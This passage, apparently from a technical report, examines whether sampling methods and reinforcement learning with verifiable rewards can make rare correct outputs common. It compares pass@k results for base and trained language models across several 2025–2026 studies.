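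1. Retrieve high-reward examples relevant to the query and the task.
2. Have the base model rewrite the retrieved responses in the format and style of the target task.
3. Put the rewritten examples in the prompt and draw $N$ responses.
4. Select the response with the highest reward.

Rewriting the retrieved examples helps because they may come from another source or have a different format, and the model could imitate those features instead of the quality of the answer. In earlier work on restyled examples, *RIDE* (Hua, 2025) reported improvements over the best baseline of up to 0.10, 0.22 and 0.32 points on three chat benchmarks scored out of 5.

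Lei and colleagues tested several base models on mathematics and safety. They report better performance than before at the same $N$, and equal performance at a smaller $N$. The method's scores include 88.7% on GSM8K and 54.4% on MATH500, but the gain from the examples has to be measured against plain best-of-N with the same base model. Retrieval also needs a check for near-duplicates, because a stored solution to almost the same problem can reveal the answer.

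### When nothing has succeeded yet

If no attempt has succeeded and no suitable example exists, the prompt can still include failed attempts with their scores. In the experiments of *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* (2026), the prompt listed eight attempts from lowest to highest score, followed by a request for a better one. The procedure can be repeated with each new batch, but the paper's theory doesn't guarantee steady improvement. If every attempt scores zero, the scores don't show which attempts came closer to succeeding, so this approach needs partial credit, as multilevel splitting does.

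A critique of a failed answer provides information that a zero score lacks. *CritICL* (Zhu, 2026) collects typical failures of weaker models from the same family and uses critiques of them as examples in the prompt. This relies on models of different sizes in a family tending to fail in similar ways. One version predicts which failures are likely for each question, and the other uses the same general list for every question. Zhu reports that the method consistently beat ordinary worked examples and matched or beat methods that generate many more answers.

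Ruling out mistakes has limited value when success is extremely rare. If a critique eliminates 90% of the bad programs and the remaining programs keep their relative probabilities, the success rate rises only from one in a million to one in 100,000. Raising it to one in a thousand would require eliminating 99.9% of the bad programs.

Another option is to divide the sampling budget among many different prompts. With 3,000 draws each, a prompt that succeeds one time in a thousand has a 95% chance of producing at least one success. Testing a thousand prompts this way would use 3 million draws, the same as the original plan, so the search is worthwhile if clearly more than one prompt in a thousand has at least that success rate. The prompts should differ in substance, for example by suggesting different algorithms or breaking the task into different parts.

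A prompt can also supply facts that the model lacks. If every program the model writes fails because it calls functions that don't exist in an unfamiliar library, adding the library's documentation to the prompt may greatly raise the success rate. If the prompt instead included more of the model's own guesses, the model would probably repeat the mistake.

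## Whether training gets past the base model's limits

In reinforcement learning, a checker scores the model's attempts at a prompt, and an update to the model's parameters makes high-scoring attempts more likely. When the checker is a program, such as a test suite, researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. If such training could make a one-in-a-million output common, later users would need only a few draws each to get it.

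### When every attempt fails

The method trains on the model's own samples, so, like best-of-N, it can find a high-reward output only if the model samples one. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used version, draws a group of attempts at each prompt. It gives each attempt an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The update makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely. If one of 16 attempts succeeds, its advantage is 3.9 and that of each failure is −0.26. If all 16 fail, every reward equals the average, so the prompt gives the update no information about how to succeed.

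All 16 attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^{16}$:

| Success rate $p$ | Chance that all 16 fail | Average number of groups until one contains a success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 85.1% | 6.7 |
| 0.000001 | 99.998% | 62,500 |

A run that visits each prompt 100 times would get about 15 useful groups from the first prompt and would have a 0.16% chance of getting even one from the second.

### A tilt in theory, many small steps in practice

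The KL-penalised objective at the start of the report is also a common training objective, and its exact solution is the tilted target. For a pass/fail reward, the tilt multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every prompt:

$$\frac{q}{1-q} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p},$$

where $q$ is the success rate after training. At $\beta = 0.1$ the factor is about 22,000, so a success rate of one in a million becomes 2.2%. At $\beta = 0.05$ it becomes 99.8%. The ideal solution can therefore make a rare output common, provided its base probability isn't zero. It also never lowers the success rate on any prompt.

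Actual training approaches this solution through many updates, each estimated from a limited number of samples. Best-of-N can multiply an output's probability by at most $N$, but the gains from training compound because each round samples from the updated model. Six tenfold increases would raise the probability of a one-in-a-million output to nearly 1.

An update on one prompt also changes the model's behaviour on others. Suppose again that a good program takes six steps, each of which the base model gets right 10% of the time. The model succeeds often enough to learn from easier prompts that need only one or two of these steps. If training on them raised its accuracy on each step to 90%, its success rate on the full program would rise from one in a million to 53% before any attempt at the full program had succeeded.

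Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, models a solution strategy's weight after training time $\tau$ as proportional to its starting weight times $e^{\tau f}$, where $f$ is its average success rate across prompts. Suppose a strategy starts with a weight of one in a million and succeeds 50 percentage points more often than the alternatives. It reaches half the total weight at $\tau = 27.6$. This calculation assumes exact averages, but a real run with 1,024 attempts per update would draw the strategy about once in a thousand updates.

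### Base models that catch up

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents the best-known evidence that training stays within the base model's reach. It compares pass@k before and after training. The mathematics tests used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B, on six benchmarks ranging from school problems to AIME 2024. Other tests covered programming and mathematics with images.

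The trained models did better at $k=1$, but the base models overtook them as $k$ rose into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine percentage points at $k=128$. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a block of about 50 programming problems, another starting model solved 23 and its trained version solved 20, including one that the starting model missed.

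In a separate experiment, they followed one GRPO run and measured it on 821 held-out problems:

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The pattern had exceptions even within the paper. When Yue and colleagues compared six training algorithms, three of the six trained models were still slightly ahead of the base model on these problems at $k=256$, and all six were on MATH500.

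Lucky guesses explain only part of the base models' success. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest AIME problems that each model had solved. The base model gave at least one valid argument for five of six problems, and the trained model for four of six.

They also claim that the base model could already produce the trained model's reasoning. As evidence, they measured the base model's perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, on answers to two problems. Under the base model, the trained model's answers were about as predictable as the more predictable of the base model's own answers. Two problems are a small sample, and averaging over tokens can hide an unlikely token that the answer depends on. In a 1,000-token answer, lowering one token's probability from near certainty to one in a million raises the perplexity by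 only 1.4%.

### Crossovers and response limits

A crossover between two measured pass@k curves may be noise or a side effect of the limit on response length. Chen Yang (2026) tested for both in *When pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*. Estimates of pass@k at neighbouring values of $k$ reuse the same draws, so separate error bars at each $k$ cannot establish that the curves cross. Yang computed a 95% confidence band for the whole difference curve and counted a crossover only if the band was entirely above zero at some $k$ and entirely below zero at a larger $k$.

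At the usual limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens, this test detected a crossover in only one of nine public trained models, and that result did not hold after correction for multiple tests. The nine included four models that Yue and colleagues had used. The curves for all four visibly crossed, between $k=25$ and $k=74$, but the test detected a crossover only in the 7-billion-parameter model, and only narrowly. Failing to detect one is weak evidence that no crossover exists, because in simulations based on another of the models, the test detected a real but shallow crossover only 14% of the time with 1,000 prompts.

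The token limit matters because a response that runs out of tokens before giving an answer counts as wrong. DeepScaleR-1.5B, a trained reasoning model, gave three different results on the same 1,000 prompts:

| Token limit | Responses cut off, base / trained | Trained minus base at $k=1$ | Trained minus base at largest $k$ | Crossover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 30.6% / 12.2% | +19.1 points | +0.5 ($k=64$) | None |
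| 16,000 | 15.5% / 1.9% | +8.3 points | −1.1 ($k=256$) | Visible, but could be noise |
| 32,000 | 5.6% / 0.4% | +7.6 points | −1.5 ($k=64$) | Supported |

Here the short limit hid a crossover by cutting off the base model more often. A limit can also create a crossover if the trained model writes longer answers and always runs out of tokens on certain problems. More samples then don't help it on those problems, while the base model occasionally finishes and succeeds. In programming tests with a 2,000-token limit, the trained models ran out more often than their base and fell behind it at every $k$. At 8,000 tokens, the results did not support the conclusion that the trained models did worse than their base.

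Yang then used a 32,000-token limit on 1,060 competition problems chosen to avoid overlap with the training data. Two models with 1.5 billion parameters had supported crossovers, starting between about 10 and 60 draws. Two models with 7 billion parameters had no supported loss up to $k=128$. Crossovers are therefore real, but this kind of training does not always produce them.

### Where the losses come from

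Each of the two crossovers came from 33 of the 1,060 problems, which the base model solved at least once in 128 attempts and the trained model never solved. Without those problems, the crossover disappeared. Training had opposite effects on two AIME problems that the base model solved in 14 of 128 attempts each. One trained model solved the first 105 times and never solved the second.

Over 99% of the responses on these 33 problems finished normally, so the token limit did not cause the failures. More than half of the responses gave the same wrong answer, and in half the cases it was the base model's most common mistake. When Yang started one trained model off with the first 4,096 tokens of a correct solution, it still reached the right answer in only 17% of attempts.

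Liu's theorem concerns when such losses are unavoidable. It assumes that a model puts the same weights on its strategies for every prompt. Suppose strategy 1 always solves prompts A and B, strategy 2 always solves prompt C, and neither solves anything else. With equal weights, pass@1 is 50%. If training moves 99% of the weight to strategy 1, pass@1 rises to 66%, but prompt C's success rate falls to 1%. With two draws per prompt, the original weights already have the higher pass rate, at 75% against 67%.

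Liu proves that if each strategy has some prompts that only it can solve, any update that raises pass@1 must lower some prompt's success rate. This loss forces a crossover at large $k$ when the hardest prompts depend only on strategies with below-average success. But a strategy that is at least as good as every other on all prompts can take over without any loss, and one that is nearly as good as the specialists on every prompt sometimes can too. The loss also disappears if each prompt has its own separate policy and training follows the exact gradient.

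The theorem applies to language models only to the extent that they use the same strategy weights for every problem. But a language model can read the prompt before choosing a strategy. In the example, a model that learned to use strategy 1 on A and B and strategy 2 on C would solve all three at the first attempt. The theorem also assumes a fixed set of strategies, so it can't rule out training that teaches new ones. Liu's claim that reinforcement learning "cannot widen the reasoning frontier" is therefore a result about this theoretical model and its assumptions.

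### What changes in the trained model

Two studies from October 2026 looked for the source of the pass@1 gains. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, which raised its pass@1 on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then had the base model write the answers, but inserted the trained model's choice wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed, which was at about 4% of positions. This raised the base model's pass@1 to 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain. Just making the base model begin with "Alright", as the trained model does, recovered 35%.

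Changing a small share of the tokens can still move a model far from the base model. These answers averaged about 6,200 tokens, so 4% is about 250 choices. The base model gives each inserted token a probability of at most one half, because another token is more probable. It would make all 250 choices less than once in $10^{75}$ texts, which is why reweighting whole answers from the base model could not reproduce the trained model's texts. This figure is a poor guide to $p$, though, because many of the choices are probably unnecessary for a correct answer.

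The mixed texts also retained more variety. At $k=256$, mixing solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model alone. Mixing required running both models at every token, so each draw took more computation than a draw from the trained model alone.

In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Shan Yang (2026) compared 20 trained models with the reasoning models they started from, on physics and mathematics. Yang divided each change in pass@1 into finishing within the token limit, answering correctly once finished, and "reach". Reach is the trained model's success on problems where the starting model finished all eight attempts and got every one wrong, minus the starting model's success on problems where the trained model did the same. At limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing accounted for 82% of the change. Where the starting model already had enough tokens, most of the gain came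 from more reliable answers. Reach added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of the four problem sets.

A model that fails a problem eight times could still have a success rate as high as 31% on it, so even this small gain includes problems that the starting model could solve. Yang drew more samples or read the solutions for 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, and only 3.5% of these cases held up.

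### A trained model that stays ahead

In *AuxSpec*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) found a much larger gain on a task where the starting model was weak. The model had to turn a programming problem into a formal specification in the proof language Lean, stating precisely which inputs are valid and which outputs are correct. They first fine-tuned a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on 19,492 worked examples. Reinforcement learning then raised its pass@1 on 300 held-out problems from 18.7% to 65.7%.

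With 256 draws per problem ($k=256$), the reinforcement-trained model solved 96.3% of the problems, while the fine-tuned model it started from solved 85.7%. The trained model did better with 8 draws than the starting model did with 256. It solved 33 problems that the starting model didn't, and missed only one that the starting model solved. This is strong evidence against a general rule that the starting model catches up within a few hundred draws.

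Some of the successes may be false positives. Acceptance depended on tests and language-model judges, and human reviewers confirmed 90 of the 100 accepted outputs they checked. False positives can matter more at $k=256$, where one accepted output is enough to count a problem as solved.

Failing 256 times on each of the 33 problems also doesn't show that the starting model had no chance of solving them. By the $3/N$ rule, it shows only that the success rate on each problem is probably below 1.2%. A problem with a success rate of one in a thousand has a 77% chance of producing no success in 256 draws. If all 33 had that rate, 4,096 draws on each would solve about 32 of them. The list of problems "solved only after training" therefore depends on $k$, and it usually shrinks as the starting model gets more draws.

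Wang et al. and Yue et al. both used top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.95, which can exclude correct answers. Scoring the trained model's correct answers under the starting model without truncation is a more direct check, and it gives a lower bound on the starting model's $p$.

The difference between zero and a very small probability of success may not matter to a user. Raising a success rate from one in a million to one in two cuts the average number of draws per success from a million to two, whether or not the result counts as a new ability.

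### Power sampling

If training mostly concentrates probability on answers the base model already favours, a sampler should be able to do the same. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) tested this with power sampling, which needs no reward or training. The method aims to draw each text with probability proportional to its base-model probability raised to a power $\alpha$.

Lowering the temperature raises each token's probability to a power separately, which gives a different result from raising the whole answer's probability to that power. Suppose the first token "a" leads to one answer with probability 0.4, and "b" leads to three answers, each with an overall probability of 0.2. Squaring and rescaling the first token's probabilities gives "b" a 69% chance. Squaring the probabilities of whole answers gives a weight of 0.16 for "a" and a total of 0.12 for "b", so "a" has a 57% chance.

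Karan and Du's sampler builds the text in blocks of 192 tokens. After adding a block, it repeatedly picks a random earlier position, rewrites everything from there on, and accepts or rejects the new version with a probability that favours likelier texts. With $\alpha = 4$ and ten rewrites per block, they estimate that it generates about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. They compared it with GRPO training on mathematics problems:

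| Model and benchmark | Base model | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval (programming) | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA (science) | 27.8% | 35.3% | 38.9% | 39.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |

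On MATH500 with the Qwen model, power sampling achieved most of GRPO's gain. Low temperature alone accounted for 19 of the 25 percentage points that power sampling gained. Power sampling also kept more variety than GRPO, and its pass@k matched the base model's at large $k$. The Phi comparison is less informative, because GRPO barely helped that model on mathematics and made it worse at programming.

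The method is slow. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Sample Where You Struggle* that this is partly because much of its computation goes to rewriting from positions where the next token is nearly certain. They concentrate the rewrites where the next token is uncertain. *Power-SMC* replaces the rewrites with weighted particles. It ran 7 to 40 times faster than the original sampler and matched or beat its accuracy in 13 of 16 tests.

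The gains were much less consistent on harder problems. Zhang and colleagues found that power sampling raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score on MATH500 from 71.1% to 73.5%, while the trained model scored 84.4%. On AIME 2024, power sampling scored 9.6%, compared with 10.0% for ordinary sampling and 23.1% for the trained model. The share of AIME responses without a final answer also rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, so the sampler's own failures may partly explain the poor result.

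Power sampling favours likely texts, so it helps only when correct answers are individually likely. In the programming example, ten thousand correct programs each have a probability of one in ten billion. Suppose there are also 100 million wrong programs, each with a probability of about one in 100 million. With $\alpha = 4$, the correct programs' combined share falls from one in a million under the base model to one in a trillion under the target distribution. If a single correct program had all of that one-in-a-million probability, its share would rise to one half, but the sampler would still have to find it.

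### What supplies the missing probability

**Demonstrations** give the model correct answers that it did not have to sample. Chen Yang trained five versions of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, four with reinforcement learning (GRPO) and one on reference solutions to 1,405 problems. He tested them on 3,000 new problems, with up to 4,096 draws for the hard ones. With one draw per problem ($k=1$), one GRPO model gained 23 percentage points and the model trained on solutions gained 12. All four GRPO models fell behind the base model at around 200 draws. At 4,096 draws, they solved 10 to 17 fewer problems than the base model, while the model trained on solutions still solved 24 more. Yue and colleagues likewise found that a model trained on a stronger model's reasoning outperformed its base model at every $k$ they tested.

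Demonstrations can also make reinforcement learning possible. Wang and colleagues used a 4-billion-parameter model, and none of its first 1,200 attempts at a specification compiled. Fine-tuning on worked examples raised pass@1 to only 1.2%, but that provided some successful attempts for reinforcement learning to learn from. After 80 training steps, pass@1 was 13.7%.

**Easier tasks** can provide successes when the full task does not. The nearest measured case in *AuxSpec* is repair, in which the model receives a failed specification and its error messages. Before training, the 27-billion-parameter model succeeded at repair 44.7% of the time but wrote a correct specification from scratch only 4.5% of the time. Wang and colleagues drew 40% of each training batch from repairs of the model's own failures, mixing in the easier task throughout training instead of putting it first. The final gain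 also reflects the demonstrations and the partial credit.

Training a model on an easier version of a task doesn't guarantee that the skill carries over to the harder version. In a small experiment, Shan Yang tried five ways of giving an 8-billion-parameter model the physical setup of problems it almost never solved. None clearly improved on ordinary reinforcement learning when the model was tested on new problems without the setup. The reward raised the success rate on a problem only after the model had solved it in at least one sample.

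**Partial credit** can give a training signal even when every attempt fails. Wang and colleagues gave small rewards based on the first check a specification failed, such as 0.1 for a failure to compile and 0.2 for a failed test, and a reward of 1 only for passing every check. In 37% of the 27-billion-parameter model's groups on the specification task, none of the 16 attempts passed. A pass/fail reward would have given no signal in those groups, but partial credit produced differing scores in 88% of them.

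The reward values have to be chosen carefully, because the update reinforces any attempt that scores above its group's average. Some specifications merely restated an algorithm for the answer and received a reward of 0.1, which was below average in every group. A reward of 0.3 would have been above average in groups with no successful attempt, so training would have made these specifications more common.

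**Prolonged training** has the most mixed record. In Yue and colleagues' run, tripling the number of steps from 150 to 450 raised pass@1 but lowered pass@256. ProRL's developers trained it for unusually long on varied tasks and reported that this expanded what it could solve. In Chen Yang's test, it was one of the two models with a supported crossover. It led its base model by 11.4 percentage points at $k=1$ but trailed by 2.1 at $k=128$. On the specification task, though, the 4-billion-parameter model's pass@4 rose from 4.0% to 17.7% after 40 steps and 32.3% after 80. That model was weak at the start, and the reward gave partial credit. More steps seem most useful when the model's attempts still regularly give it something to learn from.

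Developers can also train for pass@K directly, which makes rare successes count more. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues, 2026) gives a correct answer a basic weight equal to the chance that $K-1$ other attempts would all fail, or $(1-p)^{K-1}$, where $p$ is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. With $K=8$, the weight is 93% on a prompt with $p=0.01$ and under 1% on one with $p=0.5$. The method improved average pass@256 on five mathematics benchmarks by 5.2% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 2.4% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, compared with an earlier method of this kind. With a pass/fail reward, a group in which all attempts fail still contributes nothing.
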